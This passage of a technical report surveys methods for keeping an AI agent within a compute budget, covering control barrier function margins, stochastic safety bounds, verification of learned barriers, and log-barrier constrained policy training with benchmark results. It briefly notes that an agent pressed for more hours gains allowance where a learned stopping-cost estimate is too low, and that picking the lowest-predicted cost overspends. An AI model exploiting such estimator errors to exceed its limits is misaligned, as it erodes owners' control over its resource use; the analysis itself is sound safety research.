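Suppose a meter's reading can be wrong by up to ε, and h changes by at most l for each unit change in the metered quantity. Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, keep the measured h at or above lε so that the true h cannot be negative. For a budget, l is 1, so a meter that may be off by two hours needs a two-hour margin. Some errors grow with use. A meter that misses 5% of use shows 95 hours when the agent has used 100, so a 100-hour limit needs a five-hour margin.

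For errors in the model, Garg and colleagues tighten the rule itself. If something outside the model can use up to w hours of slack per hour of clock time, the agent's own spending has to satisfy

spending rate ≤ γh − w.

With γ = 0.1 and w = 0.2, an agent with h at 10 hours may use 0.8 compute-hours per hour instead of 1. When h falls to 2 hours, the allowance is zero, so the agent has to start shutting down before then. If the error is in a job's predicted length, the filter can deduct the longest plausible length and add back the difference when the job ends.

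Checking at intervals creates a different gap. Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, point out that the ordinary rule for separate steps guarantees safety only at the moments of checking. Their version requires h to be higher at the next check by a margin of at least

(steepest slope of h) × (top speed of the system) × (time between checks).

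With ten servers and a check every six minutes, the margin is 1 × 10 × 0.1 = 1 compute-hour. Slack alone doesn't need this margin if the filter knows the spending rate, because slack never rises and so is lowest at the end of each interval. But the stopping cost K can rise and fall between checks. A job might hold large temporary files for two minutes, leaving the agent unable to save its work in time, and the checks before and after would detect nothing wrong. The top speed in the formula then has to include how fast K can grow.

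The same product gives the margin for a late meter. If readings arrive six minutes late, ten servers may have used one compute-hour that the filter hasn't counted. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) distinguishes a global margin, which is the same everywhere, from a local one, which varies with the state. A local margin suits a budget because the CBF rule slows the agent as it nears the limit. With 10 compute-hours left, the agent may run only one server, so a six-minute delay leaves about 0.1 compute-hours uncounted. The filter can also avoid most of the delay by deducting a job's hours when it approves the job.

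### Underestimating the cost of stopping

If K is actually five hours but the filter uses three, h is two hours too high. The agent can then have three hours left when it needs five, even though the meter is accurate and the filter has reported no violation. The mistake may go unnoticed until the agent first has to stop close to the limit.

One cause of model error is the delay before a stop command takes effect. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) calculates the safe region from the fallback routine as the machine will run it, with each command held until the next update. If ten servers each keep running for three minutes after the stop command, they add half a server-hour to K.

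Another cause is missing information. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (Bhave and Khound, 2026) describes a simulated aircraft that can brake with its engine when it approaches an obstacle from above. From below, it can brake only by cutting thrust, so gravity limits how hard it can brake. A barrier that took in distance and speed but not the direction of approach could not distinguish these cases, and the aircraft hit obstacles. The designer can give the barrier the missing information or require the rule to hold for the worst value consistent with what the barrier observes. If the heat-pump agent's filter counts open jobs but not the size of their files, and three open jobs can take anywhere from two to five hours to save, K has to be five. Measuring the files would usually use fewer resources than reserving the extra hours.

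These margins add up because the errors can occur at the same time. The two hours for the meter, one for its delay and two for K reduce h by five hours, in addition to the three hours already in K.

### A theorem that turned out to be false

Control theorists often model random disturbances as Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. Over any period it moves by a normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a variance proportional to the length of the period. Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, which the journal *Automatica* published in 2021, extended CBFs to systems with this kind of noise. For a zeroing CBF, the rule was

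expected rate of change of h ≥ −h.

Clark claimed that a system that always obeys this rule stays in the safe set forever with probability one. The basic version assumed that the controller knows the exact state and can apply as much control as it needs.

Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, noticed that the theorem contradicted another published result, which implied that such a system can leave the safe set in finite time. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) then refuted the theorem. By then at least five other papers had used it.

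The counterexample is Brownian motion with no control, where h is the position. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −h whenever h is positive, so the rule holds throughout the safe set. The theorem would then imply that Brownian motion starting above zero never goes below it, which is false. If h starts at 10 hours and the noise has a standard deviation of one hour over the first hour, the probability that h reaches zero is 4.6% within 25 hours, 32% within 100 hours, and 100% eventually.

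The proof has a subtle flaw. Clark divided time at the moments when h crosses a chosen level, then showed by induction that a certain bound holds on each stretch between crossings. This proves the bound for all time only if the stretches together cover all of time. But once Brownian motion touches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in the next instant, so the stretches all have zero length and the induction never gets past that instant.

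Clark had used the same argument for reciprocal CBFs, which apply the rule to a function such as 1/h. Because So and colleagues could neither repair the argument nor find a counterexample, they proved the result using local time, a standard measure of how much a random process lingers at a level, instead of counting crossings. They showed that the probability of 1/h exceeding a given value within a fixed period approaches zero as that value increases. Since 1/h becomes infinite at the edge, the system reaches the edge with probability zero.

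Written in terms of h, the reciprocal rule is

expected rate of change of h ≥ σ²/h − h²α(h),

where σ is the size of the noise in h. Near the edge the last term vanishes and σ²/h grows without limit, so the controller has to push h upward harder and harder.

An unlimited push isn't enough by itself, because it also has to grow fast enough. So and colleagues consider a push of

kσ²/h^p,

where k and p are constants. If p is below 1 and the noise does not fade away, h reaches zero with positive probability. A push of σ²/√h therefore fails even though it becomes infinite at the edge. If p is above 1, or equals 1 with k at least one half, h never reaches zero. With noise of one hour per hour as above, the weakest push that works at p = 1 has to restore slack at half an hour per hour when one hour is left, at 5 hours per hour when six minutes are left, and at 50 when 36 seconds are left.

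### An agent that can only stop

A car can brake or steer away from a boundary, but a budget agent can at most stop spending. Stopping is enough if the agent's own jobs are the only source of randomness, because the noise ends when the jobs do. But if other charges keep arriving, such as storage fees, colleagues' jobs on the same account or corrections to earlier bills, the noise continues after the agent stops. The reciprocal rule then requires a push of σ²/h, but the strongest available push is zero. No filter can guarantee with probability one that such an agent stays within its budget indefinitely.

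Nishimura and Hoshino calculate what a limited push can achieve. If the controller can push at a rate of at most U, and does so at full strength whenever h is below h₀, a system that starts at or above h₀ stays safe forever with probability at least

1 − exp(−2Uh₀/σ²).

In one simulation, U is 1, σ is 0.1 and h₀ is about 0.01, so the formula gives a probability of at least 86%. For an agent that can only stop, U is zero and the lower bound is also zero, which is no guarantee.

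Actual charges are usually worse than Brownian motion because refunds are rare. If outside charges average 0.1 hours per hour, 10 hours of slack last about 100 hours even if the agent does nothing. The shutdown routine should therefore close the account or cancel whatever produces the charges, and K should cover the charges that arrive before this takes effect. The exposure then lasts for a limited time, so the designer can bound the risk.

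### Bounds over a fixed number of steps

Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, ask only that a system stay safe for H steps with a chosen probability. If the chance of breaking the CBF rule is at most δ at each step, the whole run stays safe with probability at least

(1 − δ)^H.

A 1% risk per step thus guarantees only 82% over 20 steps. For 95% over 20 steps, δ can be at most 0.26%.

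The slack needed depends on what the designer knows about the charges. Suppose the rule requires only that h stay positive, and the designer knows only the mean and standard deviation of the next charge. Mestres and colleagues then use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for a distribution of any shape. The expected h after each step has to be at least √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations, or about 20 at this δ. If the standard deviation is half an hour, the agent has to leave about 10 hours of slack. If the designer also knows that the charges are normally distributed, 2.8 standard deviations, or 1.4 hours, are enough.

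A designer who has past records but doesn't know the moments of the charge can use the scenario approach, which permits an action only if it would have satisfied the rule under every recorded charge. By the approach's formula, about 3,000 independent records give 99% confidence in the 95% guarantee. The records must come from the same distribution as future charges, so the guarantee would no longer apply if the provider changed its prices.

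Mestres and colleagues tried a related method on a four-legged robot crossing a slanted, slippery ramp. The robot consistently slid out of the safe area with a filter that ignored the disturbances, but stayed inside in four of five runs with a filter based on 5,000 recorded steps. Five runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the improvement is clear.

Bounding each step separately is wasteful when long jobs and short ones tend to cancel out. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, bound the risk for the whole run. Suppose the heat-pump agent has 97 hours after setting aside three for shutdown, and plans 20 simulations. Each has an expected length of at most 4 hours and a standard deviation of at most 1 hour, and none exceeds its expected length by more than 3 hours. The expected total is 80 hours, which leaves 17. Their bound uses Freedman's inequality,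 a result about sums of random amounts:

P(overrun) ≤ (v / (m + v))^(m + v) · e^m.

Here m = 17/3 is the expected leftover divided by the largest excess, and v = 20/9 is the total variance divided by the square of that excess. The chance of an overrun is at most 1.3%.

Planning for the worst case of seven hours per simulation would allow only 13 simulations. At the other extreme, *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) relies on Ville's inequality, which uses the mean and an upper limit on h but not the variance. In this example, the inequality shows only that the chance of an overrun is at most 82%.

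The Freedman bound also holds if the agent chooses each simulation after seeing how long the earlier ones took, provided every choice stays within the stated mean, variance and largest excess. The agent may take as much risk as it can when the stakes are high, but that risk can't exceed 1.3%. An owner who accepts a 5% risk needs an expected leftover of about 14 hours, so the filter can approve simulations until their expected total reaches 83 hours.

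The bound is reliable only if its inputs are accurate. If simulations really average 5 hours, the expected total is 100 hours, and roughly three quarters of runs exceed the limit. A designer who can estimate the average only to within half an hour should use 4.5 hours in the formula. The expected leftover is then 7 hours and the bound rises to about 40%, so the agent has to plan fewer simulations.

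### Barrier functions learned by neural networks

A plain budget doesn't need a neural network, because slack can be computed by subtraction. The stopping cost may need one if it depends on many things, such as open jobs, file sizes and dependencies between results. In robotics, researchers train neural networks to represent all of h when they can't write it by hand. Training usually penalizes violations of the CBF conditions at sampled states, which doesn't guarantee that the conditions hold between those states.

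To verify a learned h, a program has to prove that h is negative in every state that breaks the limit, and that every state where h is positive or zero has an available action that satisfies the rule. A solver can search for a counterexample to these conditions, but this becomes very slow as networks grow. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, divide the states into small regions and compute linear upper and lower bounds on the network and its slopes in each one. A region passes if the bounds prove the conditions, and the network fails if they prove a violation. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the program splits the region and tries again.

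This method verified a network with two layers of 64 units in 1.7 seconds, while a solver took more than ten minutes. It also verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in under two and a half minutes, where the solver timed out. But another benchmark, also with two layers of 64 units, required 36 minutes and about three million regions. Vertovec and colleagues identify both network size and the number of state variables as bottlenecks.

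Other methods make the proof part of training. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) computes the training loss over sets of states instead of single points, so a loss of zero proves that the network is valid. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) obtains guarantees for systems with random noise, but only in up to five dimensions.

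Barriers for larger systems mostly have to be checked by sampling. *VertexCBF* (2026) learns barriers for systems with up to 13 state variables and six controls, but it has no firm bound on the network's error and relies on many simulated runs. Bhave and Khound also check their barrier for a 12-variable quadrotor only at sampled states, and describe the result as a statistical estimate. Tight control limits make verification even harder, as *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes, and an agent that can only stop has very tight limits.

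Keeping h = B − c − K and learning only K is therefore safer for a budget. If a verifier proves that the network never underestimates K by more than e hours, subtracting e from h restores the guarantee. Without a proof, the designer can set the margin to the network's largest underestimate in 99 recorded shutdowns. This margin covers the next shutdown with probability at least 99%, as long as that shutdown is drawn from the same conditions as the records. An agent under pressure to find more hours may not meet this condition, because it gains the most allowance in states where the network underestimates K.

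## Training a policy with a log barrier in its objective

A CBF filter checks the heat-pump agent's actions at run time. A log barrier can instead shape the agent's policy during training, so that the trained agent tends to stay within the limit without a filter. In most published methods, the barrier applies to average resource use, so individual runs can still exceed the limit even when training succeeds.

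### One training update

A policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers called parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. Let J be the average reward under the current parameters, C the average hours used, and s = B − C the average slack. Training tries to maximize

J + μ ln(s).

Training starts from a policy whose average spend is below the limit. The agent carries out a batch of runs, and the algorithm averages their rewards and hours. It then estimates two gradients from the same runs. The reward gradient, ∇J, is the direction of change in the parameters that raises average reward fastest, and the spend gradient, ∇C, is the direction that raises average hours fastest. To estimate ∇J, the algorithm finds the change that would make each action more likely, multiplies it by the reward that followed the action, and averages the results. For ∇C it uses the hours that followed instead.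 It then moves the parameters a small step in the direction

∇J − (μ/s)∇C

and repeats the process with new runs.

The factor μ/s is the penalty, in points, for each extra hour. Suppose μ is 10 and a finer simulation earns 3 more points but takes 4 more hours. When the agent averages 80 hours, the penalty is 0.5 points per hour, so the finer simulation gains 3 − 2 = 1 point overall and training makes it more likely. At an average of 95 hours, the penalty is 2 points per hour, so the finer simulation loses 8 − 3 = 5 points overall and training makes it less likely. The extra reward and the penalty balance at a slack of 13.3 hours. This is the planner's stopping rule, μ/G, where G is now the extra reward per extra hour on the training tasks. If every reward in training were ten times as large, the agent would settle 1.3 hours below the limit.

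The infinite penalty at the limit protects a policy in training less than it protects a planner, so step size matters as much as the barrier. If the algorithm calculates μ/s only once per batch, the penalty for each additional hour stays fixed during the update, and a large step can take the average past the limit, from 95 hours to 101.

### How much reward the barrier gives up

Liu and colleagues introduced this kind of training in 2019 as Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO). They added a log barrier to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how much one update can change the probabilities of actions. They state in their main theorem that with barrier strength 1/t and m limits, the reward is within m/t of the best possible under those limits.

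The proof uses the shadow price. At the best point under the barrier the gradient is zero, so ∇J = (μ/s)∇C. Now replace the barrier with a fixed price per hour, λ = μ/s, and consider the score

J + λ(B − C),

which is called the Lagrangian. Its gradient is also zero at this point. If the point maximizes the Lagrangian, no policy scores more than J + λs, which equals J + μ. Any policy within the limit has a slack of at least zero, so its Lagrangian score is at least its reward. The best permitted reward is therefore at most J + μ. Each further limit adds another μ, which gives mμ, or m/t.

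For the heat-pump agent with μ = 10, the bound is exact. The agent leaves 10 hours unused when an hour is worth 1 point and one hour unused when an hour is worth 10, so it gives up 10 points either way. A theorem that limits the lost reward to 10 points also limits the margin. If an hour is worth 1,000 points, the agent can leave at most 36 seconds unused before it loses more than 10 points.

The proof has a gap because a zero gradient guarantees a global maximum only for suitably convex problems. Training a neural network is not such a problem, so a point with zero gradient could be only a local maximum or not a maximum at all. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, proved a version that needs extra assumptions about the policy. Their bound on the lost reward has the same mμ term, plus one term for what the policy class cannot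 represent and another for how far the gradient is from zero.

Liu and colleagues compared IPO with a method that learns λ and with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which restricts each update to policies predicted to meet the limit. On three simulated tasks, IPO earned more reward than CPO and kept the constrained quantity lower. The method that learns λ sometimes did as well as IPO, but its results varied more during training and depended heavily on λ's starting value and learning rate.

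In one test, the barrier kept the agent well below its limit. The agent collected apples while avoiding bombs, and the researchers loosened the limit to an average of one bomb per run. CPO's average rose from about 0.8 bombs before training to about one, while IPO's fell to about 0.25. Both earned almost as much reward as the same algorithms without a limit, so the margin reduced IPO's reward very little. The test doesn't show what would have happened if bombs had stood in the way of a large reward.

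### Staying inside the limit throughout training

When an agent trains in a simulator that takes little compute, only the finished policy may need to meet the limit. But if the heat-pump agent learns on the owner's servers, its training uses real server hours, so every policy it tries during training should meet the limit too. Researchers call this stricter requirement safe exploration.

Ni and Kamgarpour guarantee it by adjusting the step size, with an algorithm that Usmanova and colleagues had developed for general optimization. Before each update, the algorithm calculates α, a cautious low estimate of the slack, and β, a cautious high estimate of how fast the slack changes in the direction of the step. The length of the step can be at most

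α / (√(Mα) + 2β),

where M limits how quickly that rate of change can itself change. If both estimates hold, one step can use up at most half the slack. With 8 hours of slack, the next policy keeps at least 4. The rule works like a CBF that allows a fall of one half per step, except that it restricts changes to the policy and not the agent's actions.

The guarantee is that, with high probability, every policy in training meets the average limit with a margin proportional to μ. It has several conditions:

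- The designer must know a starting policy that is safely inside the limit. A budget makes this fairly easy, because a policy that stops after a few hours will do.
- Near the limit, some change to the policy must increase the slack at no less than a fixed rate. If the agent is close to several limits, one change has to help with all of them. Moving to faster, more expensive servers saves hours but uses up money, whereas running fewer simulations saves both. Without this condition, the slack can become exponentially small as μ shrinks.
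- The action probabilities must change smoothly with the parameters.

The further guarantee that training ends near the best permitted reward also requires the policy to keep some randomness and be flexible enough to represent good behavior.

With safe exploration, halving the error in the final reward takes about 64 times as many samples, compared with 16 times for a leading method that keeps only the average over all training policies within the limit. In a small grid-world test, the adaptive steps kept every policy within the limit. IPO did too, but only after Ni and Kamgarpour tuned its fixed step size by hand.

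*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to training from human judgments, where the aim is a helpful language model that stays above set thresholds for harmlessness. The algorithm receives no direct measurements of reward or cost. It makes small random changes to the policy and people compare the results, so the altered policies have to be safe too. It also uses the low estimate of the slack in the barrier. For a budget with μ = 10 and slack estimated at 10 hours, give or take 3, the penalty per hour would be 10/7, or 1.43 points, instead of 1.

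In experiments on an artificial problem and a language model, Chen and colleagues' method stayed inside the limits throughout training. A method with a learned λ crossed them repeatedly but ended closer to the best possible reward. Halving the error takes about 256 times as many human judgments, which would rule out high precision in most projects.

### Starting over the limit

A policy that already averages 130 hours has a slack of −30, where the log barrier is undefined. The update formula still produces a number, which is worse than an error because training can continue with it. With μ = 10, the penalty per hour is −0.33 points, so training would reward the agent for using more hours.

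OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, avoids this in its version of IPO by replacing the penalty rate with a fixed maximum whenever the rate is negative or too high. With a maximum of 50 points per hour and μ = 10, the fixed rate applies whenever the average is less than 12 minutes below the limit or anywhere above it. OmniSafe then divides the whole update by one plus the penalty rate, so that a high rate does not cause a huge step. The fixed rate brings a policy that is over the limit back as long as an extra hour earns less than 50 points. If an extra hour earns 60, training pushes the average further over the limit, as it would with a linear penalty at the same rate.

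Another option is to continue the barrier as a straight line near the limit, which is a simple kind of relaxed barrier. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a single constant, τ. In this report's notation, μ is 1/τ, and the line begins at a slack of μ² and has a slope of 1/μ. Increasing μ to widen the margin therefore weakens the penalty at the limit. With μ = 10, the line covers the whole 100-hour budget at a slope of 0.1 points per hour, so it cannot hold back an agent that earns more than that. With μ = 0.1, the slope is 10, but an agent earning 1 point per hour keeps only six minutes of slack. It is better to choose the line's starting point separately from μ, as Feller and Ebenbauer's relaxed barrier allows.

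A third approach is to train the policy at first only to use less of the resource. Once average use is safely below the limit, say at 90 hours, the designer can add the reward and the barrier to the objective. This applies the barrier only where it is defined, but the policy still exceeds the limit during the first phase, so the approach suits a simulator better than real servers.

### Learned multipliers and exact penalties

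Instead of calculating the price of an hour from the slack, an algorithm can learn it. This is the Lagrangian or primal-dual method, and the price λ is the Lagrange multiplier. After each batch of runs,

λ(new) = max(0, λ + r(C − B)),

where r is a learning rate. Ramirez and colleagues recommend this kind of adjustable price for limits.

The weakness is that λ adjusts slowly. Suppose λ starts near zero, r is 0.035, and the agent keeps averaging 110 hours against a limit of 100. Each update then adds 0.35 to λ, so λ takes six updates to exceed the value of an hour if an hour is worth 2 points, and 58 if it is worth 20. λ also keeps rising until the average is back below 100 hours, by which time it may be much too high. The agent then uses too few hours, λ falls, and the cycle can repeat.

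The advantage of a learned multiplier λ is that it can eventually match G, the value of an hour, however large G is. λ settles at G, and the average settles at the limit. This leaves no slack unless the designer lowers the limit, whereas a barrier of fixed strength leaves some.

An exact penalty uses a fixed price and charges it only on overspending:

J − κ max(0, C − B).

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) gives a short proof that, for a convex problem, the penalized problem has the same solution as the one with the hard limit, provided κ is greater than the shadow price. Any policy over the limit then loses more from the penalty than it could gain from the extra hours. The penalty is finite and also works for a policy that starts over the limit. In the OmniSafe version, the algorithm penalizes the overspend it predicts after the update, so the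 penalty can take effect just before the average crosses the limit.

The result depends on knowing the most an hour can be worth. With κ = 20, the agent stops at 100 hours if an hour is worth 15 points, and goes over if an hour is worth 30. Setting κ very high covers more cases but also magnifies errors in the estimated spend gradient. Like the learned multiplier, an exact penalty leaves no margin below the limit.

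### A penalty that recedes

Milosevic and colleagues object to a fixed barrier because it gives up reward permanently. Their algorithm, C3PO, limits how much of the slack each update may use. It charges

κ max(0, ΔC − ws),

where ΔC is the predicted rise in average spend and w is a fraction, which they set to 0.05. With 20 hours of slack, an update can add one hour for free, and anything above that costs κ per hour. If the policy is already over the limit, the formula changes to an ordinary exact penalty.

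This is the CBF rule for separate steps with a = 0.05, again applied to training updates, but with a penalty instead of a filter. As with the CBF, the distance to the limit shrinks over time, and 20 hours of slack can fall to seven minutes after 100 updates. Milosevic and colleagues intend this, because it lets the policy approach the best permitted reward without a lasting loss of reward. They also argue that approaching the limit slowly leads to better policies, because training that reaches it early can get stuck on a mediocre one.

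They tested eight algorithms on eight simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark, with a limit of 25 on average cost. The table leaves out plain PPO, which does not take the limit into account and exceeded it on every task.

| Algorithm | How it handles the limit | Tasks within the limit | Highest average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3PO | Receding penalty | 6 of 8 | 53.4 |
| C-TRPO | Barrier built into the limit on each update | 6 of 8 | 34.0 |
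| P3O | Exact penalty | 6 of 8 | 40.9 |
| CPPO-PID | Multiplier with faster, damped adjustment | 5 of 8 | 33.3 |
| PPO-Lag | Learned multiplier | 4 of 8 | 39.2 |
| CPO | Updates restricted to predicted safe policies | 3 of 8 | 33.5 |
| P2BPO | Smoothed, more cautious exact penalty | 3 of 8 | 125 |

C3PO stayed well inside the limit on several tasks, with an average cost of 1.2 on one and 5.0 on another. But it exceeded the limit on CarButton, where a simulated car has to reach buttons without hitting anything, with an average cost of 53.4, and on PointGoal, a navigation task, with 37.9. Its reward was higher than the exact penalty's on some tasks and lower on others. The results support C3PO as a reasonable method for training in simulation, but its penalty did not reliably enforce the limit.

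### How the log barrier fares in a 2026 comparison

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) addresses the delay in learned multipliers by adding a correction to λ as soon as a policy exceeds the limit. The algorithm estimates the smallest parameter change that would remove a chosen fraction of the overspend. If the agent is 10 hours over and the fraction is 0.3, the correction aims to remove 3 hours. The correction is weaker where a small parameter change has a large effect on spending, which reduces overshooting. It is zero within the limit, so it leaves the best permitted policy unchanged.

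On nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25, CSPO ended within the limit every time. It also recovered from violations faster than the ordinary learned multiplier on all nine. Recovery averaged 3.1 rounds of training instead of 7.1 on PointGoal, and 2.3 instead of 20.7 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. Another method, whose penalty can start before the limit is reached, recovered faster than CSPO on three tasks.

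IPO ended over the limit on eight of the nine tasks. Most of the violations were small, with average costs between 25.6 and 28.6, but the average reached 30.4 on one task and 34.7 on CarButton. A true log barrier would be infinite at all of these values. Belouadah and colleagues used the OmniSafe library's version of IPO, which has a capped penalty and a fixed step size. These features probably explain much of the result, because a policy that crosses the limit then faces only a finite penalty. The comparison is therefore evidence against common implementations of the log barrier and does not contradict the guarantee for carefully limited steps.

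Small differences between algorithms deserve some caution because results for the same method can vary between papers. On CarButton, CPPO-PID passed with an average of 23.8 in the experiments by Milosevic and colleagues but failed with 32.7 in those by Belouadah and colleagues.

CSPO also stayed only slightly below the limit of 25, with average costs between 23.4 and 24.4 on the four navigation tasks, so many individual runs could have exceeded it. To get a margin for the heat-pump agent, a designer using CSPO or a learned multiplier would have to set the training limit below 100 hours and apply it to the hours used in each run.

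## Errors in learned value estimates near the limit

A log-barrier update penalizes each hour of use by μ/s points, and training has to estimate the slack s from a limited number of runs. Many algorithms also use a cost critic, a network that predicts how many more hours the agent will use. Small errors in either estimate have a large effect near the limit and little effect far from it.

### Dividing by an uncertain slack

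Suppose the heat-pump agent's runs vary in length with a standard deviation of 10 hours. The average of 100 runs then has a standard error of one hour. If μ is 10 and the true slack is 10 hours, the correct penalty is 1 point per hour, and an error of one hour either way gives 0.91 or 1.11. If the true slack is 2 hours, the correct penalty is 5. An estimate of 3 hours then gives 3.3, two-thirds of the correct value, and an estimate of 1 hour gives 10, twice the correct value.

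If those two errors are equally likely, the average penalty is 6.7, a third too high. Half of the updates still apply too small a penalty, so the higher average doesn't consistently add caution. Underestimating the slack by more than 2 hours is worse, because the estimate becomes negative and the formula then rewards using more of the resource. With normally distributed errors, this happens in 2.3% of updates, so there is a 90% chance of it happening at least once in 100 updates at this slack.

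Usmanova and colleagues bound these errors for LB-SGD, their algorithm for optimizing with a log barrier when every measurement is noisy. For a single limit and unbiased gradient estimates, the error in the update direction is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

√ln(1/δ) × (σ_J + μσ_C/ŝ + μLσ/(sŝ)).

Here σ_J, σ_C and σ are the sizes of the noise in the reward gradient, the spend gradient and the slack, ŝ is the estimated slack, and L is the fastest rate at which slack can change with the policy's parameters. The effect of noise in the reward gradient doesn't depend on the slack. Halving the slack doubles the effect of noise in the spend gradient and quadruples the effect of noise in the slack.

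The bias, which is the error that remains on average over many repetitions, is at most

μLσ / s².

With μ at 10 and both L and σ at 1, the bound on the bias is 0.1 points per hour at 10 hours of slack and 10 points per hour at one hour. The correct penalties are 1 and 10, so the bound grows from 10% of the penalty to 100%. The bound is loose far from the limit. Errors of exactly one hour either way cause a bias of only 0.01 at 10 hours, where the bound is 0.1, but 1.7 at 2 hours, where the bound is 2.5.

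Dividing one noisy quantity by another also produces extreme values much more often than a normal distribution would. The convergence guarantee fails if the noise is too large. In their experiments, Usmanova and colleagues therefore replace any measured slack below a small positive floor with that floor. Like OmniSafe's fixed maximum rate, this keeps the penalty positive when the measured slack is negative.

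### Smaller steps and larger batches

LB-SGD limits each update in two ways. Under the first, which Ni and Kamgarpour adopted, one step can use up at most half the slack. LB-SGD uses a low estimate of the slack, the measured value minus σ√ln(1/δ), where σ is the standard error and δ is the allowed chance of error per update. To be 95% sure of safety over 1,000 updates, δ has to be 0.00005, which makes the deduction 3.1 standard errors. If the standard error is one hour and the measured slack is 3 hours, the deduction leaves no slack, so the permitted step is zero and training stops without having found a good policy.

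The second limit allows for the curvature of the barrier, since a gradient measured at one point is a poor guide to the next if the slope changes quickly in between. The gradient's multiplier can be at most one divided by

M₀ + 10μM/α + 8μβ²/α²,

where α and β are the same cautious estimates as in the first rule, and M₀ and M limit how quickly the slopes of the reward and the spend can change. Close to the limit the last term dominates, so halving the slack cuts the largest multiplier to about a quarter.

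The guarantee of a margin proportional to μ also requires the noise in the slack measurement to shrink with the square of the slack. At one hour of slack, the measurement has to be 100 times as accurate as at 10 hours. The error of an average falls with the square root of the number of runs, so each update needs 10,000 times as many runs.

To halve the target error on a general non-convex problem, the algorithm needs 8 times as many updates and 16 times as many measurements per update, or 128 times as many measurements in all. The factor is 64 for convex problems and 32 for strongly convex ones, whose objective curves by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Any method for unconstrained non-convex problems needs at least 16 times as many measurements in the worst case, and Usmanova and colleagues attribute the difference to the safety requirement. If the algorithm can measure values but not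 gradients, the total number of measurements also grows with the square of the number of parameters.

*Log Barriers for Safe Non-convex Black-box Optimization* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2019) presented an earlier version of the method, which used the low slack estimate in both the barrier and the step size, as Chen and colleagues do. The 2022 version divides by the average measurement and uses the low estimate only to shorten steps. This makes the barrier less cautious but keeps the safety guarantee.

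In tests on small artificial problems, LB-SGD was much faster than methods that build a statistical model of the unknown functions. With four variables, it finished in 0.8 seconds, while a version of SafeOpt, the best-known of these methods, took 212 seconds. The noise in that test was only about 0.2% of the distance from the center of the safe region to its edge, so the result is not evidence that LB-SGD tolerates noise well.

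Usmanova and colleagues ran a harder test on three simulated robots that had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. They trained policies with about 588,000 parameters, using five random seeds for each robot. Training began on an easy version with a large goal area, which gave LB-SGD a safe starting policy, and then switched to a smaller goal. LB-SGD stayed within the cost limit after the switch, while the costs of a method with a learned multiplier rose rapidly until the multiplier adjusted. LB-SGD ended with slightly lower reward. It took its reward and cost estimates from a learned model of the environment. The model's errors may be biased, so the proof does not cover this test, but the result suggests that LB-SGD can tolerate some model error.

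### Higher stakes need more runs

The noise connects directly to the stakes, because a log barrier leaves a slack of μ/G. Suppose single runs vary with a standard deviation of v hours and each update averages n runs. The error in the average slack is v/√n, and for small errors the relative error in the penalty is that amount divided by the slack:

relative error = v / (s√n) = vG / (μ√n).

To keep the relative error at r, the number of runs has to be

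n = (vG / (μr))².

Raising the stakes tenfold therefore requires a hundred times as many runs to keep the same relative error. Relative error makes sense here because the penalty has to match G where the agent stops, and an error of 0.1 points per hour matters much less when an hour is worth 100 points. Keeping the same absolute error would require 10,000 times as many runs for each tenfold increase in the stakes.

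The inverse barrier's slope is ν/s², so an error in the slack has twice the relative effect, but at high stakes the barrier also keeps the agent further from the limit. The table shows how many runs each update needs for a 10% error when v is 10 hours, using the earlier barrier strengths, μ = 10 and ν = 100.

| Value of an hour | Slack, log barrier | Runs, log barrier | Slack, inverse barrier | Runs, inverse barrier |
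|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10 hours | 100 | 10 hours | 400 |
| 10 points | 1 hour | 10,000 | 3.2 hours | 4,000 |
| 100 points | 6 minutes | 1 million | 1 hour | 40,000 |
| 1,000 points | 36 seconds | 100 million | 19 minutes | 400,000 |

The inverse barrier needs fewer runs once an hour is worth more than 4 points. If the designer knows the stakes, scaling μ with them works even better, because the slack stays at 10 hours and 100 runs are always enough.

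Moving the log barrier to 95 hours with μ = 1 suits a planner with an exact meter, because it leaves only 6 hours unused in an ordinary run. But the agent then works one hour from the barrier, where training on averages needs 10,000 runs per update. A larger μ reduces the number of runs needed but leaves more hours unused.

Computing the penalty from each run's slack avoids dividing by an estimate, because the slack is the limit minus the metered usage. The learned parts of the agent must still predict how much of the resource an action will eventually use.

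### The action that looks cheapest

Suppose ten possible simulations would each take 10 hours, and the cost critic's predictions for them have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 hours. The lowest of the ten predictions averages only 6.9 hours, so an agent that picks the simulation with the lowest prediction tends to pick one that the critic has underestimated. With 8 hours left, it would start a simulation that appears to fit and go 2 hours over. With a hundred simulations, the lowest prediction averages 5 hours.

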